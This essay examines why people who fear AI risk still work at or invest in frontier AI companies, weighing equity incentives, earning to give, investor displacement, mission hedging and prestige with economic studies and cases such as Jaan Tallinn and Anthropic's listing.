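Most people at Anthropic can't spend their equity yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% once the company has reported its results for 2026. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The founders may have to wait a full year for some of theirs. The share price fell from $97.17 at the close of the first day to $87.64 at the close two trading days later, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

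OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided on a date, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. It was valued at $852 billion at the time (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). By September it was reportedly hoping for a valuation of more than $1 trillion, but Nolan wrote that the listing was slipping towards 2027.

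### Why a rising share price makes leaving costlier

Suppose a company grants Ruth $2 million of shares when she joins, and they vest in equal parts over four years, at $500,000 a year. By the end of her first year the share price has risen fivefold, so the three remaining batches are worth $7.5 million, or $2.5 million a year.

When Ruth joined, choosing another employer would have cost her nothing. If she moved now, the new employer would set the size of her grant at today's prices and might again offer her $500,000 a year. She would then lose $2 million a year for three years, even though the work is the same and she is no better at it.

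Share prices have risen quickly. In October, Anthropic's founders held stock worth about $99 billion at the latest private price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A month later, it was worth about $140 billion at the listing price.

Ruth keeps her vested shares even if she leaves, so they don't tie her to the job. But they give her a reason to dislike anything that would hurt the company. If governments agreed on a slowdown and the share price halved, someone with $44 million of shares would lose $22 million.

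Even a selfish employee might accept that loss in order to be safer. Suppose the slowdown cut her chance of being killed by AI from 10% to 5%. She would break even if she valued her life at

$22 million ÷ 5% = $440 million

That is far above the usual figures. At Charles Jones's value of $250,000 for a year of life, 40 years would be worth $10 million. But rich people will pay more to stay alive, and she can't use the money if she is dead. If her second $22 million would hardly improve her life, she should welcome the slowdown. If she has plans for all of it, she could fear AI, understand the odds and still oppose the slowdown out of self-interest.

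### Escaping the "permanent underclass"

Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that she had talked to many young workers in Silicon Valley who sought jobs at AI companies specifically because they feared being trapped in a "permanent underclass". Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI will soon do most of the work that people are paid for.
2. After that, only people who own part of the AI industry will have any economic power.
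3. The best way for someone without wealth to get a share is to work for a frontier company.
4. So it is worth joining one soon.

This motive is consistent with believing that AI is dangerous. If Omar thinks he can't affect whether AI kills everyone, he may as well prepare for the future in which it doesn't.

The third step is weaker now that anyone with some savings can buy Anthropic shares on the stock market, but a job there is still a way to get a large stake without having money first. The second step is a guess about politics as much as technology, since governments could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds.

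Sun says the phrase is partly an "edgy joke" and that most people don't literally believe in a permanent underclass, even if they expect mass job losses. She also accepts that one could call it an ordinary fear of being poor. She takes it seriously because of where people are going to work. A friend doing a doctorate in AI at Berkeley told her that about half the friend's cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI companies. Some had picked their dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for the same companies.

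The Berkeley story is second-hand and covers one cohort. Those students may also have wanted the computing power, the colleagues or a high salary. Sun's private conversations are better evidence, because people gain little from admitting they took a job out of fear for their own finances.

A person who sells $17 million of shares and puts the proceeds into ordinary investments is safe from most kinds of poverty. If she stays at the company after that, fear of ending up in the underclass should no longer be the reason.

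### What people charge for work they disapprove of

If people dislike doing harm, employers may have to pay them extra to do it. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?*, the economist Robert Frank (1996) asked students at Cornell University to choose between pairs of similar jobs with the same pay. In one pair, the job was writing advertisements for either the American Cancer Society or Camel cigarettes. Nearly nine in ten chose the charity. On average, they said Camel would have to pay about $24,000 more a year before they switched, and the median was $15,000.

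The students gave up no pay by giving those answers, but Frank also found that Cornell graduates in nonprofit jobs earned much less than those who worked for businesses, even after he accounted for their field of study and academic performance.

In *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber combined surveys about which kinds of work people consider immoral with administrative wage records, and found that work with a worse reputation paid more. The records alone can't rule out that such jobs pay more because they attract more skilled people, so the researchers also set up a labour market in the laboratory. Immoral work paid more there too, and the people who minded least about acting immorally were the most likely to end up doing it.

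This sorting can make the premium disappear. Suppose again that a company has 100 jobs and that 1,000 engineers could do them. Nine hundred would want another $200,000 a year to work on something dangerous, and the other 100 don't mind. The company can fill every job without paying extra. If it needs 200 engineers, it has to pay the premium to 100 who do mind, and it may have to pay the same to everyone else.

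Nobody seems to have measured the pay premium for dangerous AI work. The $1.3 million a year that Anthropic spends on the average employee certainly isn't that premium, because rich companies are bidding for the very few people who can do the research. A proper estimate would compare each person's pay with what they could earn in equally demanding work that they thought harmless, such as designing trading software. Another approach would compare the pay of safety researchers with that of equally skilled people at the same company who make models more powerful.

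The premium is probably small. Many engineers don't think AI is especially dangerous, and others think their own company makes it safer. Frank's results suggest that people in the second group would accept less money, so their premium could be negative. But pay can be a motive even when it includes no premium for danger. If Omar can earn $1 million more at a frontier company than anywhere else, he has a strong reason to go there, even if the company is paying only for his skill.

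### Refused offers and token pay

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire its rivals' researchers with offers that Sam Altman said included signing bonuses of $100 million. Some accepted. Dario Amodei said many people at Anthropic had refused, and some wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg. He also told staff that the company would keep its fixed pay levels rather than match individual offers. Anthropic's seven founders also get almost equal pay (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*).

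The refusals of Meta's offers count against the idea that these researchers wanted the most money they could get immediately. They are weaker evidence of whether the researchers preferred Anthropic for its safety work, its prospects or the people there. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at its listing, so staff who kept their shares may have done very well by staying. Someone who foresaw this could have refused Meta out of greed. Amodei also has good reason to praise his employees' loyalty, and he didn't say how many refused or how much they gave up.

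A large pay package doesn't always keep people, either. Kabir reports that a researcher left Meta in September 2026 after only a year, despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

Some supporters have accepted almost no pay or equity. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped organise the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, agreed to advise Musk's xAI for a salary of one dollar and no shares. Pay can't have been his motive, but influence, access or prestige would explain his decision. He also had another job, so he gave up much less money by working for a dollar than a full-time engineer would.

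Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. He was already wealthy from other investments, and running OpenAI has made him one of the most powerful people in the industry. His case shows that someone can push a frontier company forward as fast as anybody without owning shares in it, but it doesn't show that he is there to make AI safe.

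### Money to give away

Some people take a well-paid job in order to donate the money, which is known as earning to give. This fits with the argument that if they don't build the technology, someone else will. By this reasoning, if Omar turns down a job at an AI company, the company will hire another engineer who does the same harm and keeps the salary. If Omar accepts, he can give the money to charities that make AI safer.

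This works only if his donations lower the risk by more than his presence raises it. That is much harder to achieve if the other engineer then goes to a rival. He would also have to choose which charities to support, and their effect on the risk is as hard to measure as his own.

Anthropic encourages charitable giving by matching the shares its employees pledge. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff. About half the employees take part. Canelakes cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the company would add roughly $53 billion. By these figures, staff have pledged around 9% of what they own, or 22% if the $232 billion total includes the founders' shares.

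The scheme also gives a generous employee more reason to stay. Suppose $10 million of Ruth's shares have yet to vest, and she plans to pledge half of them with a three-to-one match. If she resigned now, she would lose the $5 million she planned to keep, and charities would lose $20 million. A colleague with the same shares who planned to donate nothing would lose only $10 million.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth about $112 billion at the listing price. The promises are not legally binding, and the company's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom, and their shares still have selling restrictions. No gift under these pledges is publicly known.

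The sums known to have reached charities are tiny by comparison. In November, Anthropic promised $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, separately from the founders' pledges. The first $500,000 went to four recipients, including a food bank and a toy programme. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit but has not announced when the fund will start paying out.

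If the founders keep their pledge, each would still have about $4 billion at the listing price, so they would give up little personal comfort. Amodei wrote in January that people leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge does not require the founders to give up control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, owned by a company the founders organised, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no right to profits. A separate trust chooses most of the board.

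Some evidence suggests that the founders cared about giving before they had money to give. According to Pollard, Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students sharing a car, they discussed which charities do the most good. Kaplan told this story in 2025, so it is a memory rather than a record from the time. The story makes it more believable that the founders meant their pledge, but it does little to explain why they founded an AI company.

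A donor who expects a catastrophe within a few years shouldn't wait long to pay for preventing one. Until the listing, staff had a fair excuse for waiting, because they had few chances to sell. Some who could sell reportedly used the proceeds to exercise stock options, hoping to have more to give later. From next spring that excuse will be much weaker. Employees could still move their shares into donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to a charity. How they use the money in 2027 will be better evidence of their intentions than the pledges are now.

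### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable purpose to make money. The case made public hundreds of private messages and journal entries. These are unusually good evidence because the writers weren't trying to impress anyone.

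In 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, Brockman asked himself in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that making money from a for-profit company sounded great. But elsewhere in the journal he worried that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him, calling the idea "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI has said that Musk's lawyers took the entries out of context.

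Brockman clearly thought about becoming very rich while deciding how OpenAI should be organised, which is strong evidence that money was one of his motives by 2017. It is much weaker evidence about his motives in 2015, when he helped start a nonprofit in which nobody could own shares. His journal also contains moral doubts, which a man who cared only about money would have had no reason to write down for himself.

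OpenAI says that in 2017 Musk asked for a majority of the shares in any for-profit version of the company and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk disputes OpenAI's account of his split from it, and the two were opponents in court when OpenAI published these claims.

In May 2026, after three weeks of evidence in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury therefore never considered his central claim, that the company had abandoned its duty to humanity in pursuit of profit (Miami Herald).

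### Money as bait and money as bias

Someone who joins a company for reasons other than money can still find that her shares affect what she believes. When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, a reader asked why he would accept shares, since he would be advising on how Claude should behave and could lose a fortune if he advised slowing down. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but said he would take the shares for now because the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, and he also mentioned security, helping his family and perhaps raising children. He said he might give up the shares later.

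That answer is more candid than most. It also shows why the two effects need separating, because Carlsmith could have joined for the influence and still had a financial stake of millions of dollars in his later opinions.

Another Anthropic employee wrote that they regularly argued for measures that would cost the company money and could not remember thinking about their shares while doing it. A reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments support the objection, though they can't show that this employee was biased. The employee has made a legally binding pledge to give half the shares away, which should reduce the problem but not remove it, because someone who badly wants to fund a charity also wants the share price to rise.

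Bargaining experiments show how easily a financial interest changes people's judgement. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a road accident. One played the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they bargained over compensation with real money at stake. When the students knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Reading the evidence with something to gain had given the two sides different ideas of what was fair.

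An employee with shares reads safety reports from the same position as the students who already knew their roles. But nobody has run the experiment at an AI company, where the sums are much larger and people have months to think and colleagues who may challenge them.

Some employees have been willing to risk or give up money. Only weeks before Anthropic's listing, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and Marks added that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept building. Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he resigned, and Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Some OpenAI staff may have been less willing to risk money in November 2023, when employees demanded Altman's return while a sale of their shares was pending.

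The evidence from AI companies is stronger for the claim that people join for money than for the claim that owning shares later biases their judgement. Researchers admitted to Sun that money was a reason they joined, though they had no need to, and Brockman admitted something close to this in his journal. The claim about shares depends mostly on experiments with students. But it probably applies to more of the people who fear AI, because someone who joined to reduce the risk receives the same shares as someone who joined to get rich.

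If employees sell shares next spring and then resign, their motives will be hard to judge. They may have been waiting for the money, or they may have wanted to leave for years and finally feel able to afford it. Someone who sells most of her shares and stays will give better evidence that she works there for reasons other than the money.

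## Investors and funders: displacing other money, gaining a voice, hedging

An investor who fears AI may still invest in an AI company to take the place of investors who care less about safety, to gain a say in what the company does, or to have more money in the situations where it could do most to reduce the danger. She can't argue, as an employee might, that she catches faults others would miss, because her money buys the same computers as anyone else's.

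### New money and traded shares

A start-up gets money to spend on staff and computers when it sells new shares, but not when one shareholder sells existing shares to another. Anthropic therefore received nothing in 2024 when the administrators of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold Anthropic shares to institutional investors. FTX had owned roughly 8% of the company, and the shares sold for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

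Demand for traded shares still helps a company a little by pushing up their price. A higher price lets the company raise more money the next time it issues shares, and makes the shares it offers new staff more attractive. But one ordinary investor hardly moves the share price of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

An early investor can matter far more. Suppose that Lena puts $20 million into the first round of a new AI company, and that other people would have supplied 90% of that money if she had stayed out. Then

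extra money for the company = $20 million × (1 − 90%) = $2 million

If nobody else would have paid, she has supplied the whole $20 million and may have decided whether the company exists.

But the owners of the $18 million she kept out still have it to invest, and they might put it into restaurants or a rival AI company. If they choose the rival, Lena's investment adds $20 million to the AI industry, even though her chosen company has only $2 million more than it would have had without her.

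### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, is the best-documented example of someone who invested in AI because he feared it. He told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he had come across Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays in about 2008. He was sceptical until the two men talked for four hours in March 2009, when Yudkowsky convinced him, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He later invested in DeepMind, founded in 2010, and joined its board.

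By Tallinn's own account, his fears about AI came before his investment in DeepMind. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, says instead that the investment prompted his fears, in which case fear could not explain why he invested. Tallinn's account is more detailed, and he met Yudkowsky before DeepMind existed.

Tallinn eventually put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, and told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but he also thought that "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed everyone up. He discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares around then. He also worried that investing would look like approval. The computer scientist Wei Dai has given the same concern as a big reason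 for not investing in Anthropic.

By 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had petitioned for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and neither Anthropic nor the other AI companies he had funded signed. Anthropic said it never signed petitions. Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between the companies' private concern and their public reluctance to do anything about it. He still considered Anthropic much more careful than its rivals, but he wasn't sure anyone should be doing the work it was doing.

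Tallinn has since become more alarmed. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people failed to keep AI under control (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He wants a moratorium on training that would still let people use existing models. The Trump administration had stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, which he called a step in the right direction.

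Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is worth about $18 billion, according to *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026). That is 20 times his entire fortune in 2019, which one publication estimated at $900 million. A moratorium could cost him billions, so his campaign for one is some evidence that he isn't motivated by money, though he could easily afford the loss.

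### Whether other investors stood ready

Tallinn believes Anthropic would have raised the money without him. He wrote in an online discussion in 2025 that well-known AI founders have no trouble finding investors, and that Anthropic's founders might even have got a better price for their shares from others. In his view, they turned to people like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. He thought it plausible, though unclear, that having such investors helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

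Tallinn has an obvious reason to think his money made little difference, since otherwise he helped create a company he now wants to stop. But the list of his fellow investors supports this view. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put tens of millions of dollars into the same round, when Anthropic was valued at $461 million (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall*). Schmidt had met Amodei years earlier through a mutual friend and didn't need Tallinn to introduce them. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Amodei approached Tallinn among other possible investors, whereas Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the plan.

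Later funding rounds are weaker evidence of whether other investors would have replaced Tallinn's money in 2021. Anthropic announced that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, led its second round and that Tallinn also invested. Google put in $300 million in early 2023. By then ChatGPT had shown how much money there might be in language models, and an investor who was eager in 2023 might have declined in 2021. Anthropic would probably have existed without Tallinn, perhaps a few months later or with different early staff.

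Tallinn's investment could keep other money out only for a while. When Anthropic raised its third round in 2023, it reported that a partner at Spark Capital, an ordinary venture capital firm, had joined its board. The company also needed far more money than people like Tallinn could supply. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9 billion on computing, or about $50 million a day. At that rate, the 2021 round would have lasted two and a half days.

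Displacing other investors does have one lasting benefit. If a venture capital fund had bought Tallinn's shares, its clients would now have the $18 billion. Instead the money belongs to Tallinn, who has spent 17 years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe and has said he will spend the proceeds on that effort.

### Whether the money came with conditions

An investor who supplies money when it is scarce can demand something in return, such as a seat on the board, a veto over large training runs, or a promise to stop if the company's models reach a certain level of ability before it can control them.

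Tallinn's money is not publicly known to have come with any such condition. Anthropic (2021) announced that it would spend the money on computationally intensive research into large-scale AI systems that people could steer and interpret. That plan involved building large AI systems as well as trying to make them steerable and interpretable.

Tallinn could have had a seat on Anthropic's board but told Manifold that he didn't want one, because it would have been a conflict of interest and interfered with his work with groups such as the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a safety-minded researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024, so Tallinn had a representative he trusted there for a few years, while Anthropic grew from a research group into a company with a leading commercial model.

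An investor who mainly wanted influence would probably have taken the seat. Refusing it left Tallinn free to campaign against the whole industry, which he has done, but he gave up the part of the investment most likely to change what Anthropic did.

Tallinn has little say at Anthropic now. When the podcast's host asked whether he had helped persuade the company to delay releasing its Mythos model, he said he had not done so directly. He said each investor's voice had shrunk as the company grew, and things moved too fast to follow from outside San Francisco. He added that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

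Schmidt's stake shows how quickly an early investor's share can shrink. If he invested $20 million at the 2021 valuation, he bought more than 4% of Anthropic. Osmonbekov cites a report that Schmidt now owns 1%. He may have sold some shares, but companies also dilute early investors whenever they issue shares to others.

### What Musk, Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz obtained

Elon Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" rather than for a return, and that he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Musk invested $5 million after DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis warned him about AI. But in Kahn's account, the investment itself awakened Musk's worries, as with Tallinn. If so, Musk can't have originally invested to watch a danger.

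Musk's investment in DeepMind let him see how fast the technology was improving, but it gave him no control over who owned the company. When Google moved to buy DeepMind, Musk tried and failed to put together a rival bid. Google completed the purchase in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, but for years it wouldn't say who sat on it. Musk helped found OpenAI the next year, as one would expect of someone who wanted more than to observe the technology's progress, and he has since started a frontier company of his own.

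In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years to gain a voice there, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit, Open Philanthropy received no shares and could not profit from the grant. It disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI.

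Karnofsky sat on the board until 2021. During that time OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, accepted $1 billion from Microsoft and built GPT-3, so the seat didn't prevent the kind of growth that many safety advocates now regret. The seat may have had effects that outsiders can't see. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He thought it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had done more harm than good, but suspected that it took the dangers more seriously than whatever company would have taken its place.

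Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board the year Karnofsky left it, and in 2023 she was one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman. If the grant helped put people like her on the board, it bought real power, though Altman soon returned as chief executive.

Critics say the $30 million grant sped OpenAI up. Its defenders reply that the sum was small next to those that followed, so even a slight improvement in OpenAI's attention to safety would have been worth the price. The grant also made OpenAI seem a respectable place to work to people who worried about AI, and this effect may have mattered more. In an online discussion, one defender guessed that such people had sped up AI by six months to three years by working there, but thought that they had probably done good overall and that most would have gone to OpenAI without the grant.

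According to the EA Forum's *Anthropic*, Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and his fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Karnofsky had advised him to invest. Moskovitz did not join the board, but Muehlhauser, who did, worked for Open Philanthropy. In early 2025, Moskovitz reportedly moved a stake then worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle so that he would not personally profit from it.

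That transfer makes it unlikely that he kept the shares for his own gain. It is weaker evidence of why he bought them in 2021, because he would have done the same thing whether he wanted to help a safer company, displace other investors, or have more to give away.

### Selling shares or voting them

Someone who owns shares in a company she considers dangerous can sell them or try to use her vote. Economists have compared these options as forms of exit and voice, the choice Albert Hirschman described for members of any organisation.

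Selling a company's shares is supposed to make it more expensive for the company to raise money. If enough people refuse to own the shares, the price falls until others are willing to buy them, and the company then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen show that this effect is larger when investors with more of the world's capital join the boycott and when the shunned companies make up more of the market. It is smaller when the shunned shares rise and fall with the rest of the market, because other investors can then easily replace shares they already own with the shunned ones.

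Berk and van Binsbergen used figures for real stock markets and found that boycotting companies' shares has too small an effect to change what the companies build. Boycotters would need to control more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise the target companies' cost of capital by one percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that investors who want to change a company should buy its shares and use their rights as owners.

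*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company's shareholders $1 billion and spare other people $10 billion of harm. Lena owns a millionth of the company, so the measure would cost her $1,000. If she gives strangers' losses even a thousandth of the weight she gives her own, sparing them $10 billion is worth

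$10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million

to her, and she should vote for the measure in case her vote decides the result. If she sells her shares instead, she gives up an investment she wanted and the measure is no more likely to pass.

Broccardo and her colleagues found that voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while selling shares does so only if all investors care a great deal. If most investors are entirely selfish, selling works better because the selfish majority wins every vote.

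Their result assumes that shareholders' votes decide what the company does, but at frontier companies they mostly don't. Before Anthropic listed, it prepared to protect its founders from pressure by outside shareholders (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*), and the founders kept most of the votes when it listed. Google's founders and Mark Zuckerberg also have most of the votes at their companies, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI.

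This protection could make a company safer, since shareholders who want faster profits can't overrule a founder who wants to slow down. But someone who bought a few Anthropic shares in its $81 billion listing can't sensibly say she did it to have a voice. She can ask questions and propose resolutions, but the founders can outvote her and everybody who agrees with her.

By the same reasoning, Tallinn's decision to keep his shares after 2023 is weak evidence of anything. If he had sold them to another investor, Anthropic would have lost no money and gained a shareholder who worried less. His decisions to invest new money in 2021 and again in the second round are stronger evidence.

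### Impact or a clean conscience

Many people want their investments to match their values, whether or not they think their choices affect the danger from AI. An investor who refuses to own AI shares may not want to profit from something she thinks is wrong. Another may buy Anthropic rather than Google because she wants to side with the company she considers more careful.

Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues separated these motives in *The Moral Preferences of Investors*. They auctioned shares in imaginary companies, some of which gave money to charity while others took money from it. People bid more for the generous companies and less for the harmful ones, in proportion to the sums involved. The experimenters also varied whether the charity's gain depended on the participant buying the share. This made no difference to the bids, although somebody who wanted to help the charity should have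 paid extra only when the gain depended on their purchase.

Florian Heeb and colleagues similarly found in *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2023) that experienced private investors would pay a substantial amount for a fund that cut carbon emissions, but not significantly more for one that cut ten times as much. This was true even of people who described themselves as dedicated to investing for impact. When investors saw several funds side by side, they responded to how the funds ranked, but not to the size of the differences. Choosing a sustainable fund made them feel good regardless of how much it achieved.

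These experiments are some evidence that a typical buyer of "responsible" AI shares has not thought about what effect her money has. They don't apply well to Tallinn, who has publicly argued about the effects of his investments for years and changed his mind about some of them.

Whether an investor considers who else would fund a start-up helps show if she wants to displace careless money or only to own part of a company she admires. To displace careless money, she should look for funding rounds that already have plenty of willing buyers, because her money adds least there to what the company can spend. She should stay out if the company would fail without her, unless she thinks the world needs it. If she only wants to own part of the company, she has no reason to ask who else is buying. Tallinn's belief that Anthropic could easily have raised the money elsewhere therefore fits his stated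 aim, provided he already believed it in 2021.

### Hedging

Someone can also buy AI shares as a hedge, a bet that pays off when things go badly, because the shares will be worth most if the danger grows. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran applied this idea to charities in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. She argued that a foundation that fights pollution may do more good by owning shares in the polluter. If the company booms, there will be more pollution, but the foundation will also have more money to fight it. In a 2018 essay, Hauke Hillebrandt extended the argument to other causes, including AI safety. He and Roth Tran call this strategy mission hedging.

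Suppose Lena has $100 to invest and plans to give away whatever it becomes. If there is an AI boom, AI shares will turn her $100 into $200, and if there isn't they will fall to $50. A fund that tracks the whole stock market will be worth $125 either way. A boom is as likely as not, so both investments have the same expected value of $125. But a boom also brings the danger closer, and a dollar spent on safety then does three times as much good. Counting the good that one dollar does without a boom as one unit, she gets:

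| | Boom | No boom | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $200 × 3 = 600 | $50 × 1 = 50 | 325 |
| Index fund | $125 × 3 = 375 | $125 × 1 = 125 | 250 |

On average the AI shares earn her no more money, but they do 75 units more good because they pay out when money is most useful.

This calculation leaves out any harm from the investment itself. If her $100 helps AI companies enough to cause more than 75 units of harm, she should buy the fund instead. The harm is probably close to zero if she buys traded shares, but it could be much larger if she puts new money into a start-up's first round. A person who only wants to hedge should therefore buy shares from other investors rather than join a first round. She also doesn't need to choose the most careful company, and a chip maker might be a better hedge.

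The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a dollar does more good in a boom. If it did the same good either way, both investments would produce 125 units of good. If it did half as much in a boom, the index fund would do more good, 94 units to 75. A boom makes other donors rich too. Anthropic's employees alone have pledged an estimated $23 billion of stock, and if much of it goes to AI safety, there may be more money than capable people to spend it on. A boom may also leave too little time for research to help. But politicians and the public pay more attention to AI once it starts to frighten them, so money for campaigning could achieve much more than it would have ten years earlier.

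Donations can also backfire. Tallinn told Manifold that he could be much more certain his donations would have an effect than that the effect would be good, since a lot of technical safety research has turned out to help companies build more capable models. If some of the work Lena funds makes AI more dangerous, having more money to give during a boom is less of an advantage.

Tallinn himself has argued for hedging. In the online discussion in 2025, he summed up his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He pointed out that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed more if AI advances quickly. But two years earlier he had said he invested to displace other people's money. The hedging argument appears in the public record only after he had said that this first plan had failed, so it is better evidence of why he kept his shares than of why he bought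 them.

A hedge also has to pay out in time. Tallinn said he couldn't give as much as people might expect from his wealth, partly because much of it was hard to sell. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his best-known channel, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he said about half of his giving didn't appear on its list. Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, he can sell far more of them as any restrictions end, and he should do so soon because he thinks little time is left.

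## Status, friendship and the appeal of the work

A researcher who has sold enough shares to be rich for life may keep working at a frontier AI company. She may enjoy being admired, like her colleagues, want to know whether the next model will work, or want to be there when something historic happens. These motives lead to different behaviour, though people often group them together as ego.

Someone who wants prestige wants the respect of people whose opinion she values. Belonging means having a place among friends and colleagues, whether or not outsiders admire them. Curiosity is the wish to find something out. Someone who wants to take part in history wants to contribute to a historic event, not just read about it afterwards.

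Suppose Omar, the engineer who makes training runs faster, learns that his next project will be secret for the rest of his life. If he works for prestige, he should lose interest. If he mainly wants to belong, he should follow his the whole team if it moves to another company, as most of OpenAI's staff were ready to do in November 2023. If he works out of curiosity, he has less reason to stay once the company starts publishing everything it learns. If he wants to take part in building AI, none of these changes should matter much as long as he still can.

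### How these motives work unnoticed

Few people would tell a friend that they accept a risk to everyone's life because their job is fun. They are more likely to give one of the respectable arguments, and to believe it, because enjoying the job makes the argument seem better than it is.

Prestige makes the argument from influence more persuasive, because a researcher who meets important people every week can easily come to think they would listen to her about safety. Friendship makes it easier to believe that someone else would build AI less carefully, because she knows how thoughtful her own colleagues are and doesn't know the people at the rival company. If she longs to try the newest model, she will readily agree that safety research requires using it. And someone who wants to take part in a great event has an obvious motive to believe it will happen with or without him.

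The errors can be small. To justify staying for the chance to act later, Ruth, the engineer who tests models, needed to be more than one-third likely to act. Her estimates of 80% for being close enough to the problem, 70% for recognising it and 60% for risking her career just met that threshold. Suppose the true figures were 65%, 60% and 50%:

65% × 60% × 50% ≈ 20%

No single estimate was wildly wrong, but together they turned a reason to leave into a reason to stay.

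In a comment on Elmore's post about the corrupting effect of AI companies, Jason suggested that people systematically underestimate how much prestige will affect their judgement. Elmore thinks friendship affects judgement too. She wrote that many people who worry about AI believe the companies are good, or at least that Anthropic is, because they defer to their friends.

Other people's calm can strongly affect how someone reacts to a possible danger. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley (1968) had students fill in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When asked, participants in Latané and Darley's experiments repeatedly denied that the others had influenced them, which is one reason Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's accounts of their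 own motives.

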